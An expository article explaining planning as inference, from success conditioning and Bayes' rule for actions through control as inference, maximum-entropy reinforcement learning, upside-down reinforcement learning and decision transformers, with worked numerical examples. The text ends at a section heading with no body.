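# Planning as Inference: Conditioning Sequence Predictors on Desired Outcomes

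## What does it mean to plan by conditioning a predictor?

Planning as inference is a way of choosing actions with a model that only makes predictions. Its users train the model on records of what people or machines did and what happened next. They then use it to predict which actions usually came before the result they want, and carry out those actions. The idea developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward, and versions of it are now used in robotics, game playing and the training of language models. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, summarizes them all as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

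Planning by conditioning a predictor is attractive mostly because neural networks learn to predict quickly and stably from huge, mixed datasets, while searching directly for high-scoring behavior can take enormous numbers of trial runs. Jang (2021) therefore proposed in *Just Ask for Generalization* to learn every policy in the data, good and bad, by plain prediction, and then condition the model to produce the good one. Jang cited AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its developers found that imitating all human players, with information such as each player's skill level as an extra input, worked better than imitating only experts.

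Conditioning a predictor on good behavior is still different from searching for the best behavior. We can show the difference in one line of probability theory, after defining a few terms.

### Predictors, policies and trajectories

A sequence predictor is a model that gives the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as a word, an action or an observation. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, define it as a function that takes the beginning of any sequence and returns a probability for every possible next item. The model can generate a whole sequence by repeatedly drawing an item from these probabilities and appending it. The probability of a full sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the items before it, so a model that predicts one step at a time also assigns a probability to every complete sequence.

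Reinforcement learning has standard terms for describing sequences that record an agent acting in the world, most of which are defined in *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually by giving a probability to each action in each state. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number for how well things are going, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Often only the ending counts, so the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A trajectory is the full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards in order.

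An environment is deterministic if an action in a given state always has the same result, as when you type a letter into a document. It is stochastic if chance also affects the result, as when you wait for a bus.

The prior policy, which much of the literature calls the behavior policy, describes the behavior of whoever produced the training trajectories, whether one person or many people of mixed ability. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) use "prior" for the fixed starting point and "policy" for what one is trying to improve, although both are the same kind of object, a table of action probabilities.

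A predictor becomes an agent when someone carries out its predictions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can play chess because it predicts a grandmaster's moves. But most collections of games contain few grandmasters, and a model of ordinary players will mostly predict ordinary moves. To get better moves, the user can apply outcome conditioning, which here means asking for the next move given that the player went on to win.

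### Bayes' rule for actions

Take one state *s* and one action *a*. There are two ways to work out the chance that a person in *s* both takes *a* and goes on to succeed. One is to multiply the chance of taking *a* by the chance of success after *a*. The other is to multiply the overall chance of success by the share of successes in which the person took *a*. Both products are the same number, and dividing through by the overall chance of success gives Bayes' rule for actions:

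P(*a* | *s*, success) = P(*a* | *s*) × P(success | *s*, *a*) / P(success | *s*)

The vertical bar means "given". P(*a* | *s*) is the prior policy. P(success | *s*, *a*) is how often the action led to success in the data. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the left side is proportional to the prior times the success rate. The success-conditioned policy is to take each action with the probability on the left.

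Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same rule with a requested return in place of success, the form decision transformers use. The policy re-weights the behavior in the data by how often each action led to that return. Control as inference, a framework for graded rewards, defines a yes-or-no "optimality" event that becomes more probable as reward rises.

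Two methods are commonly used to obtain the success-conditioned policy. The first is to discard the failed trajectories and train a predictor on the rest. Russo points out that the ideal result of this training is exactly the success-conditioned policy. The second is to train on all the trajectories, with each one's outcome as an extra input, and set that input to "success" when acting. The two methods give the same policy if the data is unlimited and the model is perfect. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that with less data, training on the failures as well can sometimes improve the model's predictions about the successes.

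Now for some numbers. Suppose 100 commuters leave similar homes for the same office:

| | Bus | Bicycle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Arrived on time | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Chance of arriving on time | 50% | 90% | 66% |
| Share of punctual commuters | 45.5% | 54.5% | 100% |

The bottom row follows from Bayes' rule. The prior times the success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the bus and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the bicycle, and dividing each by their sum, 0.66, gives the shares. A new commuter who follows the success-conditioned policy therefore cycles 54.5% of the time, up from 40%, and arrives on time with probability 0.545 × 0.9 + 0.455 × 0.5, or 71.8%, up from 66%. Always cycling would give 90%, so conditioning achieves about 6 of the possible 24 percentage points of improvement.

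The bus keeps a large share of the probability because it started with a large share and gets people to work on time in half of cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of success rates, so it doesn't eliminate the second-best option. Cycling is 1.8 times as likely as the bus to get someone to work on time, so the odds of cycling against taking the bus go from 2:3 to 6:5. When the options have similar success rates, the odds barely change. In one of Russo's examples, people choose equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and conditioning on success closes only 1% of the gap between that even split and always taking the better action.

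If a second group of commuters adopts the conditioned policy, and someone conditions again on their punctuality, cycling rises to 68.4% and punctuality to 77.3%. Each further round multiplies the odds of cycling by 1.8. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove for a broad class of problems that repeated conditioning approaches the best performance possible with the actions that the starting policy already took. If nobody in the original data took a taxi, the probability of taking one stays at zero however many rounds follow.

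Conditioning on success also selects for good luck. Every commuter in the successful group arrived on time, by definition, but copying their choices leads to on-time arrival only 71.8% of the time. Some of the punctual bus riders had light traffic that morning, which a new commuter can't copy. Russo makes the same distinction between choices and luck for whole trajectories, and adds that the gap disappears in deterministic environments, where luck plays no part.

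### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks a predictor for a good plan may want to know what successful people did, what action makes success most likely, or what action is best given how the planner will act later. These questions can have quite different answers.

Conditioning a predictor on success yields what successful people did, which depends heavily on what was popular. *Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2020) gives an example in which a player wants to roll a one and can choose between a fair die and a loaded die that always lands on one. Suppose 99 of every 100 past rolls used the fair die. Then about 94% of the ones rolled came from the fair die. A predictor that gives the fair die a probability of 94%, conditional on a one, is accurate about the data, but it is a terrible guide to which die to choose because the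 fair die lands on one only a sixth of the time.

Finding the action that makes success most likely requires removing the effect of each action's popularity. Paster and colleagues do this by dividing the action's probability given success by its prior probability. For cycling, the ratio is 54.5 / 40, or 1.36; for the bus, it is 45.5 / 60, or 0.76. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the action's success rate divided by the average success rate, so the action with the highest ratio also has the highest chance of success. A planner that always takes that action will always cycle, and will always pick up the loaded die.

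GLAMOR trains one predictor of action sequences given a goal and another of action sequences with no goal stated, then searches for a sequence with a high ratio of the first predictor's probability to the second's. On 17 of 21 tasks from Atari games and simulated control problems, it reached goals at least as accurately as two earlier methods, one of which learns by imitating its own past behavior, relabeled with the goals it happened to reach. The systems also differed in other ways, so the results can't be attributed to the division alone. But it matters that the maximizing in GLAMOR happens in the search, a separate step that its designers added to the predictors.

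Division corrects only for popularity. If the cyclists were punctual because they lived nearer the office, switching to a bicycle would not make a bus rider punctual, and we could not detect this from the same counts.

When one choice leads to another, the planner's later behavior also matters. In Karwowski and Douglas's example, a runner in a mountain race first picks a ridge trail or a forest trail, and each trail then forks. One ridge branch leads quickly to the finish and a certain prize, and the other ends in a chasm. Both forest branches reach the finish slowly and earn the prize with probability 3/4. If past runners chose at random at every fork, half of those on the ridge and three quarters of those in the forest won the prize. The forest therefore looks better, and conditioning on the prize gives the forest trail a 60% probability at the first choice.

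But a runner who conditions on the prize again at the second fork will never take the branch to the chasm, so for that runner the ridge always leads to the prize. Preferring the forest is therefore a mistake for this runner, though it is correct for one who will run like the crowd after the first fork. Reinforcement learning has separate symbols for the two cases, which OpenAI's introduction defines. Q^π(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following policy π, while Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking *a* and then acting optimally. The success rate in Bayes' rule is a Q^π where π is the prior policy.

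The mistake can also run the other way. A beginner who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice needs the grandmaster's next ten moves as well.

### Why this matters for language models

Language models are very large sequence predictors. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a first phase of training in which a model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books. Text generation fits the vocabulary above fairly well. In Russo's version, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the environment is deterministic because adding a token to a text has only one result.

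*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning on certain text existing in the world, and counts fine-tuning (further training after the first phase) as another way to impose a condition. A user who types "a correct and elegant proof follows" is asking for text given a good outcome. A company does the same at greater expense when it collects a model's answers, keeps the ones people rated highly and trains the model on those.

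Conditioning on success can have a stronger effect in the language case than the commuter example suggests, because the text alone determines the outcome. If success means passing a fixed check, such as giving the right final answer, then a model that conditioned perfectly on success would pass every time, since no outside event like traffic could make it fail. It would keep the relative frequencies of passing answers from its training data. Real models only approximate this conditioning, and doing it well is difficult because knowing which opening words lead to a correct proof may be about as hard as finding the proof.

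How far a conditioned model moves from its data therefore affects both what it can do and how much people can trust it. A model that stays close will mostly produce plans that people might have written, with human limits. An optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, however unlikely it was beforehand. This makes it harder to trust, because a wrong answer that passes the check scores as well as a right one. Hubinger and colleagues regard careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of predictive models. Douglas and colleagues study what happens when developers retrain such models on their own outputs, which removes some of the limits that remain with conditioning alone. They offer the work as a start on explaining how a capacity to optimize for goals could emerge from prediction.

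## How does control as inference turn rewards into probabilities?

Conditioning on success requires an event that either happened or did not. Many tasks provide only a number, such as minutes of delay or liters of fuel burned. For these tasks, control as inference adds an optimality event, which the planner treats as success.

Control as inference uses the mathematics of perception. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, points out that programs already infer which states of the world are probable given sensor readings. A planner can use the same methods to infer which actions are probable given a desired outcome.

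### Where the idea came from

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the link between estimation and control to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for smoothing noisy measurements could also solve control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar connection for learning from reward. They found conditions under which a learning procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989 always raises the average return, even when it changes the parameters a lot in one step. They proved this by mapping the procedure onto expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between inferring hidden quantities and refitting a model to them.

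Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, then computed their posterior probabilities given that the agent reaches a goal within a set number of steps. In 2006, Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey used expectation-maximization to find policies with the highest expected reward. Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, extended the approach to problems in which the agent can't see the full state.

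Levine's tutorial describes how others reached similar equations from different starting points. Emanuel Todorov (2006) studied problems in which the agent in effect picks its next state directly, which makes the planning equations linear after a change of variables. Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) inferred the rewards that would explain people's behavior. Matthew Botvinick and Toussaint (2012) used planning as inference to model decision making in the brain. The tutorial put much of this work into a single notation, which later papers commonly use and criticize.

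### The optimality variable

Levine adds a variable O to each time step, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal". The word is only a label here. What matters is the probability that Levine assigns to it:

P(O = 1 | *s*, *a*) = exp(*r*(*s*, *a*))

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A reward of 0 gives a 100% probability that the step is optimal, −1 gives 37%, −2 gives 14%, and −10 gives about 0.005%. Positive rewards would give probabilities above 100%, so the formula needs rewards of zero or less. A designer can meet this requirement by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward, which doesn't change which behavior is best in an episode of fixed length.

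The exponential may look arbitrary, but it turns sums into products. The probability that every step of a trajectory is optimal is the product of the steps' probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The result is simply exp(total reward). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of a trajectory τ:

P(τ | every step optimal) ∝ P(τ) × exp(total reward of τ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(τ) is the probability that the prior policy and the environment together produce the trajectory. The re-weighting is the same as in the commuter example, except that exp(total reward) replaces the success rate.

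Suppose a courier can take a left road or a right road. The left road takes 1 minute and leads to a fork, where one lane takes 1 minute and the other takes 3. The right road takes 2 minutes and leads to a single lane that takes 1 minute. The reward is minus the number of minutes, and under the prior policy the courier takes each available option with equal probability.

| Route | Total reward | Prior probability | exp(total reward) | Posterior probability |
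|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, fast lane | −2 | 25% | 0.135 | 53.4% |
| Left, slow lane | −4 | 25% | 0.018 | 7.2% |
| Right | −3 | 50% | 0.050 | 39.3% |

The fastest route gains the most probability, but the right road keeps a large share because its prior was high, as with the commuters' bus. If all the routes had started equally probable, the ranking by posterior probability would have matched the ranking by reward.

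### Soft values and the policy

Nobody can list every trajectory in a long task, since their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Levine's method reaches the same answer by working backwards from the last step. It uses two quantities. Q(*s*, *a*) is the logarithm of the probability that every step from now on is optimal, given that the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. V(*s*) is the logarithm of that probability before the agent picks an action. In a deterministic environment, with *s′* as the next state, they obey two equations:

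Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + V(*s′*)

V(*s*) = log Σ P(*a* | *s*) × exp(Q(*s*, *a*))

The sum Σ runs over all actions, and P(*a* | *s*) is the prior policy. At the last step there is no next state, so Q is the reward. Levine assumes a uniform prior and drops it from the equations. This loses no generality, because a designer can include any other prior in the rewards.

At the courier's fork, the two lanes have Q values of −1 and −3. V at the fork is −1.57, which lies between their average, −2, and their maximum, −1. Ordinary planning would use the maximum, whereas V is a "soft" maximum, which is why Q and V are called the soft Q-function and soft value function. One step earlier, the left road has a Q of −1 − 1.57 = −2.57, and the right road has a Q of −2 − 1 = −3.

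The policy follows from these values:

π(*a* | *s*) = P(*a* | *s*) × exp(Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*))

The courier goes left with probability 61%, which matches the sum of the probabilities of the two left-hand routes in the table. The formula is again Bayes' rule for actions, where exp(Q) is the success rate after the action and exp(V) is the average success rate in that state.

Unlike plain success, the optimality event has an adjustable strength, which Levine sets by dividing the rewards by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, every reward in the example becomes ten times as large and the courier goes left 99.99% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero in a deterministic environment, the policy approaches the one that ordinary planning would find.

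### Why exact conditioning is too optimistic

All this works well until chance enters. When an action can lead to several next states, exact conditioning changes the equation for Q to

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + log E[exp(V(*s′*))]

where E means the average over the possible next states. Exponentials grow so quickly that one very good outcome can dominate the average, however terrible the others are.

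For example, an agent might face a single choice between two actions. Action A yields a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability, and action B always yields −2. A yields −5 on average, so B is better. With a uniform prior, though, exact conditioning on optimality favors A. After A, the probability of optimality is 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10), or just over 0.5. After B, it is exp(−2), or about 0.135. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives A a probability of about 79%.

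Bayes' rule is applied correctly here, and the conditioned policy does raise the chance of the optimality event from 32% to 42%. But it lowers the average reward from −3.5, the average for choosing at random, to −4.4. When outcomes are random, the optimality event is a poor proxy for reward, because its probability given an outcome can't fall below zero, however bad that outcome is. If A's bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, exact conditioning would still choose A about 79% of the time.

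Lowering the temperature makes the gamble more attractive. If every reward were ten times as large, exact conditioning would almost always pick A. If every reward were a tenth as large, A's share would fall to 46%, but only because rewards would barely affect the policy.

Levine attributes the problem to a false assumption that the agent can control chance. The posterior covers whole trajectories, so conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of chance outcomes as well as those of actions. Among optimal trajectories that begin with A, the good outcome occurs in all but about one in 22,000, while in reality it occurs half the time. The resulting policy is what a planner would choose if it could influence the coin, with a penalty for doing so. Models trained to act given a high return can likewise favor actions that led to high returns through luck.

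### Holding the world fixed

Levine's remedy is to let the planner change only the policy. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to use with the closest one from a more convenient set. Here the set contains every distribution over trajectories that combines some policy with the environment's true dynamics. "Closest" means the smallest KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another as an average log ratio of their probabilities.

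The true dynamics appear in both distributions, so they cancel out of the ratio. What remains is a policy that maximizes

E[total reward] − E[Σ log(π(*a* | *s*) / P(*a* | *s*))]

The second term is the policy's KL divergence from the prior policy, added up over the steps. Working backwards as before, V keeps its soft maximum over actions, but the equation for Q becomes

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[V(*s′*)]

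The soft maximum applies only to what the agent chooses. Chance gets a plain average.

| | Exact conditioning | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Q of A | −0.69 | −5 |
| Q of B | −2 | −2 |
| Probability of choosing A | 79% | 5% |
| Average reward | −4.4 | −2.1 |

The planner still sometimes chooses A, the gamble, because a policy that always chose B would be further from the prior. Lowering the temperature now pushes A's probability towards zero, as it should.

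If the prior is uniform, the KL term is a constant minus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. The planner then maximizes reward plus entropy, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The name comes from Ziebart's group, which encountered the same optimism when inferring people's rewards from their behavior. In 2010 the group proposed a "causal" version of its method, which Levine notes yields exactly the fixed-dynamics algorithm. Replacing the uniform prior with a pretrained language model gives the KL-regularized objective that developers use to fine-tune such models.

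Maximizing entropy changes what agents learn. Levine describes a four-legged robot rewarded for speed in any direction. Standard reinforcement learning would teach it to run in one arbitrary direction, whereas the best maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions equally often. That policy is a good starting point for later training on a particular direction. Unlike the common method of rewarding random choices in whatever states the agent happens to visit, maximizing entropy also steers the agent towards states where it will have many good options left.

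The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Some methods weight recorded actions by their reward and train a policy to imitate the weighted data, which minimizes the divergence from the data to the policy. In Levine's example, actions −1 and +1 earn high rewards and action 0 earns a low one. A policy limited to a single peak fits the weighted data best by centering on 0, the worst action. The variational method instead minimizes the divergence from the policy to the data, which is smallest when the policy settles on one of the good actions. A flexible sequence predictor can represent both peaks, so it doesn't have to center on 0.

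### Which type of inference is planning?

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) address why the standard calculation needs the variational fix if planning is inference. They argue that researchers have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations, and that none of the usual ones matches planning when chance affects the results.

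Marginal inference, the exact conditioning described above, adds up the probabilities of all trajectories. With a uniform prior, its overall score measures how well an agent would do by acting at random, so it tends to be too low for situations where a skilled agent could do well. MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable combination of actions and results. Suppose one action has ten possible results, each with a 10% probability and all successful, while another action succeeds in only one way, with a 20% probability. MAP inference selects the second action because it compares single trajectories without adding up the ten successes.

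Marginal MAP inference corrects this by adding up the results for each sequence of actions and choosing the best sequence. But the whole sequence is fixed in advance. If a coin lands in plain view and a player must then name the face, any plan fixed beforehand wins half the time, while a player who looks at the coin always wins. Planning means finding the best policy, in which each action can depend on what has happened so far.

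Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write all of these as versions of one variational problem. The versions share a term for rewards and dynamics and differ only in how much entropy they add to it. Marginal inference adds the entropy of both the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Planning inference, the type they define, adds only the environment's entropy. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning lies between the two because it also adds part of the entropy of the agent's choices.

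Their version also has a separate setting for risk, λ. At λ = 1, planning inference scores an action by the average of exp(reward), so it always chooses A over B. As λ approaches zero, it maximizes the ordinary average reward and chooses B. In the same limit, the penalty for assuming false dynamics grows without bound, which forces the calculation to use the true ones. This limit therefore produces Levine's fix when the agent is also rewarded for entropy. Exact conditioning ties the two settings together, so making the agent pursue reward more strongly also makes it more risk-seeking.

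In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, a planner doesn't need to average over random outcomes or react to unexpected ones, so MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference give the same best value. Marginal inference can still misjudge how good a situation is, but it favors the right actions if the only aim is to reach one of a set of goals. The usual methods therefore suit environments with little randomness, including many standard planning problems.

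Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on 5,000 artificial problems with varying amounts of randomness, each small enough to compute the usual types of inference exactly. They compared these exact results with value belief propagation, an approximate algorithm for planning inference that can also handle problems with enormous numbers of states. When randomness was high, the approximate algorithm beat exact versions of all the usual types. When randomness was low, exact MAP and marginal MAP inference did better, so approximation error can outweigh the benefit of computing the right quantity.

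In another test, the agent could accept a penalty to reduce how much it had to react to its environment. A planner based on marginal MAP inference did so and earned a reward of 0.33, while value belief propagation did not and earned 1. The group also ran six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition. Value belief propagation roughly matched the best existing methods on the four that were nearly deterministic, and clearly beat the marginal MAP planner on the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin. The evidence for a large benefit comes from artificial problems built to show it, which had more randomness than any of the competition tasks.

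### What if the agent doesn't know the environment?

Everything so far assumes that the planner knows how the environment works, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn this. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the popular framework leaves out the agent's uncertainty about the environment, even though it uses the terms "posterior" and "optimality". Its "posterior" is computed from exponentiated rewards and generally has little to do with the probability that an action is the best one given the data.

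Their simplest example has many actions and one unknown. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal odds, and the agent doesn't know which. All the other actions pay slightly less than 1. An agent with many episodes ahead should try action 2 once. If it pays 2, the agent can keep choosing it forever. If it pays −2, the agent has lost 3 points compared with choosing action 1 and can switch. The average loss is 1.5.

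Soft Q-learning, which is derived from the inference framework, weights each action by the exponential of its estimated average reward. The average for action 2 is 0, and every other action has a higher estimate. With 100 actions, the agent tries action 2 about once in 270 episodes at a temperature of 1, and about once in 14,600 at a temperature of 0.2. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that soft Q-learning's average loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. Thompson sampling, an older method that draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts optimally for it, loses only 2 on average.

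They also tested a grid called DeepSea, in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. It reaches the only prize by going right every time, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. An agent that moves at random on a 20-step grid finds the prize about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling worked on large grids and soft Q-learning did not. This was true of both small table-based versions and versions with neural networks.

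Their repair, K-learning, restores the optimism that the variational fix removed, but applies it to the agent's uncertainty about its environment. For each action, the agent averages the exponential of the action's value over all the environments it considers possible. In the example, the chance of a reward of 2 dominates this average. The agent tries action 2 in 1.4% of first episodes at a temperature of 1, and in 43% at a temperature of 0.2. Optimism is useful here because trying action 2 once permanently resolves the uncertainty. In the earlier example, the result of trying action A doesn't help predict the next one, because the coin is tossed afresh each time.

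The objection mainly concerns problems where exploration is the bottleneck. O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that the framework's algorithms perform extremely well on other problems and are easy to implement with neural networks. They also leave open whether K-learning's advantages carry over to large problems. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues assume known rewards and dynamics, so their agent doesn't need to explore. But O'Donoghue and colleagues' result undercuts one advantage that Levine claims for maximum-entropy methods, that they provide a natural way to explore. Entropy makes an agent try things at random, and random trials rarely produce a long sequence of correct moves. For a predictor trained on a fixed set of records, this matters most when its own behavior generates the records for the next round of training.

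Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, also combines goals with inference. It holds that perception, learning and action all work by improving the same internal model of the world. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) find that the two approaches differ mainly in how they represent goals. Control as inference adds the optimality variable to an unbiased model of the world, while active inference builds the goals into the model itself, as a prior under which the agent expects to observe what it prefers. A thirsty agent, for instance, would predict that it will soon be drinking and act to make the prediction come true. Building goals into the model also produces a term that rewards actions for the information they are expected to provide about the state of the world. Active inference agents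 therefore have a reason to look for particular facts, while control as inference provides only random exploration.

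## How do upside-down reinforcement learning and decision transformers work?

Control as inference calculates a conditioned policy from known rewards and dynamics. Upside-down reinforcement learning trains a network to output the conditioned policy directly, using only records of past behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) presents this as a reversal of the usual approach, in which a network predicts how much reward will follow a given state and action. The reversed network takes in a state and a desired amount of reward, and outputs an action.

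The reversal turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that already contain the right answer. This had looked impossible, because an agent finds out how well its action turned out but not which action would have been best. Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich wrote of this conversion in 2004, "In general, there is no way to do this." *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes them and turns the reversal into a practical algorithm.

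### Every episode is a correct example of something

The missing answers come from hindsight. Suppose an agent plays a game badly and scores 3 points in 40 moves. Its moves are still a good example of how to get that result, so the network can learn from them as long as its input includes the command "score 3 points in 40 moves".

A command has two parts, the desired return and the horizon, which is the number of steps allowed. Any two moments in an episode provide a training example. The state and action come from the first moment, and the horizon and return come from the steps between the two. Schmidhuber calculates that one episode of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples. The same episodes can also provide examples for commands of the form "get more than this much", since an agent that earned 10 points also earned more than 5.

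Srivastava and colleagues call the trained network a behavior function. With unlimited data, it would equal a ratio of two counts:

B(*a* | *s*, *R*, *h*) = N(*s*, *a*, *R*, *h*) / N(*s*, *R*, *h*)

The denominator counts every recorded stretch that starts in state *s*, lasts *h* steps and earns a total of *R*. The numerator counts only those that begin with action *a*. This is Bayes' rule for actions again, with success defined as earning exactly *R* in *h* steps.

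In their toy example, an agent can take action 1, which earns 2 points and leads to a second state, or action 2, which earns 1 point and ends the episode. The only move from the second state, action 3, loses a point. The behavior function gives action 1 if the command is 2 points in one step, and action 2 if the command is 1 point in one step. It gives action 1 again for 1 point in two steps, because action 3 then reduces the total from 2 points to 1.

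A table of counts has no entry for a command that nobody has fulfilled, so Srivastava and colleagues use a neural network, which may generalize. For example, after hitting a ball a few times and seeing how fast it goes, an agent should be able to guess how to make it go faster.

### Where does the improvement come from?

A behavior function is meant to produce whatever return it is commanded to, even a low one. Srivastava and colleagues push it toward high returns by training it only on the best episodes collected so far and by commanding higher and higher returns. After each round of training, they take the top few episodes and command a return between that group's average and one standard deviation above it. They add the resulting episodes to the data and repeat the cycle. During an episode, the program subtracts each reward from the desired return and one step from the horizon, so the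 command always gives the return and the number of steps that remain.

They compared this algorithm with established ones on four tasks, with 20 runs each. On a moon-landing task, it did about as well as one established algorithm and worse than another, but it clearly beat both on a survival task in the game Doom. On a swimming robot, it beat two algorithms and matched a third. It took much longer than the others to learn to balance a double pendulum, and some runs never succeeded.

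The researchers then withheld all reward until the end of each episode. Most of the competing algorithms became unstable, slowed drastically or failed, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance. Value-based methods use bootstrapping, which means they learn how good an action is partly from their own estimate for the next state, so information about a late reward travels back step by step. A behavior function receives the total reward as an input, so it doesn't need to pass that information back through a series of estimates.

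The agents also produced mediocre results when given commands for them. For one moon-landing agent, the requested and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98, even though the later stages of training had mostly used high-scoring episodes.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar method at about the same time and derived it from an optimization problem. They look for the distribution over trajectories that has the highest average return while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the data. With Z as the return of trajectory τ, the solution is

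p\*(τ, Z) ∝ p(τ, Z) × exp(Z / β)

where p describes the data and β acts as a temperature. The weight depends only on Z, so the solution splits into two parts:

p\*(τ | Z) = p(τ | Z)

p\*(Z) ∝ p(Z) × exp(Z / β)

The first part is to match the data's distribution of trajectories for each return, which ordinary prediction can learn to do. The second part is to request high returns more often than they occur in the data. All of the improvement comes from applying the exponential weight to these requests, whereas control as inference applies it to trajectories. In stochastic environments, the method is optimistic in the same way as exact conditioning.

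Kumar and colleagues' second version conditions on the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the average result from the same state. A return of 50 can be excellent from a bad state but poor from a good one, and the advantage corrects for this. The second version worked better, but it needs a learned estimate of the average result, which upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to avoid. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

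### Goals instead of returns

A command can also specify a state to reach. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) builds on the fact that every trajectory shows how to reach its final state. If a robot arm misses its target and stops against a wall, its movements are still an example of how to reach the wall. The paper's method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, repeatedly picks a goal, lets the current policy attempt it, relabels the attempt with the states the agent reached, and retrains on everything collected so far.

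They prove that in a deterministic environment this training finds the best possible goal-reaching policy if the data-collecting policy gives every action some chance and the network learns perfectly. This holds because every action the ideal network outputs came from a trajectory that reached the goal in exactly the remaining number of steps, so when actions have fixed results, the goal stays within reach after every step. If the learned action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most ε in every situation, the chance of reaching the goal falls by less than ε times the number of steps.

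Success here means being at the goal when time runs out. The argument would fail if the agent had to arrive as early as possible, because a roundabout route shows how to reach the goal but not how to reach it quickly.

### Inside the decision transformer

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) did the prediction task with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, without trying actions itself.

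The decision transformer represents each time step with three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. A trajectory becomes the sequence

R₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, R₂, *s*₂, *a*₂, …

where R₁ is the sum of all rewards from step 1 to the end, R₂ the sum from step 2 to the end, and so on. Chen and colleagues use these sums in place of the individual rewards because the model has to choose actions that fit future reward, and past rewards don't specify that.

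A separate learned layer for each kind of token turns the token into a list of 128 numbers. The model then adds a code for the time step, which is the same for all three tokens in that step. The transformer processes the most recent steps at once, using 20 steps for most of the robot tasks and 30 or 50 for Atari games. A mask blocks each position from using later tokens. The model predicts an action at the position of each state token.

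The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the recorded actions, not whether those actions led to high returns. For discrete actions such as button presses, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. For continuous actions such as motor forces, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Squared error can make the model average two good actions into a bad one, as with the single-peaked policy in Levine's example.

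To use the trained model, someone chooses a target return and the program runs a loop:

1. It gives the model the target as the first return-to-go, along with the starting state.
2. The model outputs an action, and the agent carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the resulting reward from the target.
4. It adds the action, the new target and the new state to the sequence, and returns to step 2.

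If the target is 100 and the first action earns 3 points, the next return-to-go is 97. The subtraction keeps the sequence in the format of the training data, where the return-to-go always falls by the reward just earned.

### Shortest paths from random walks

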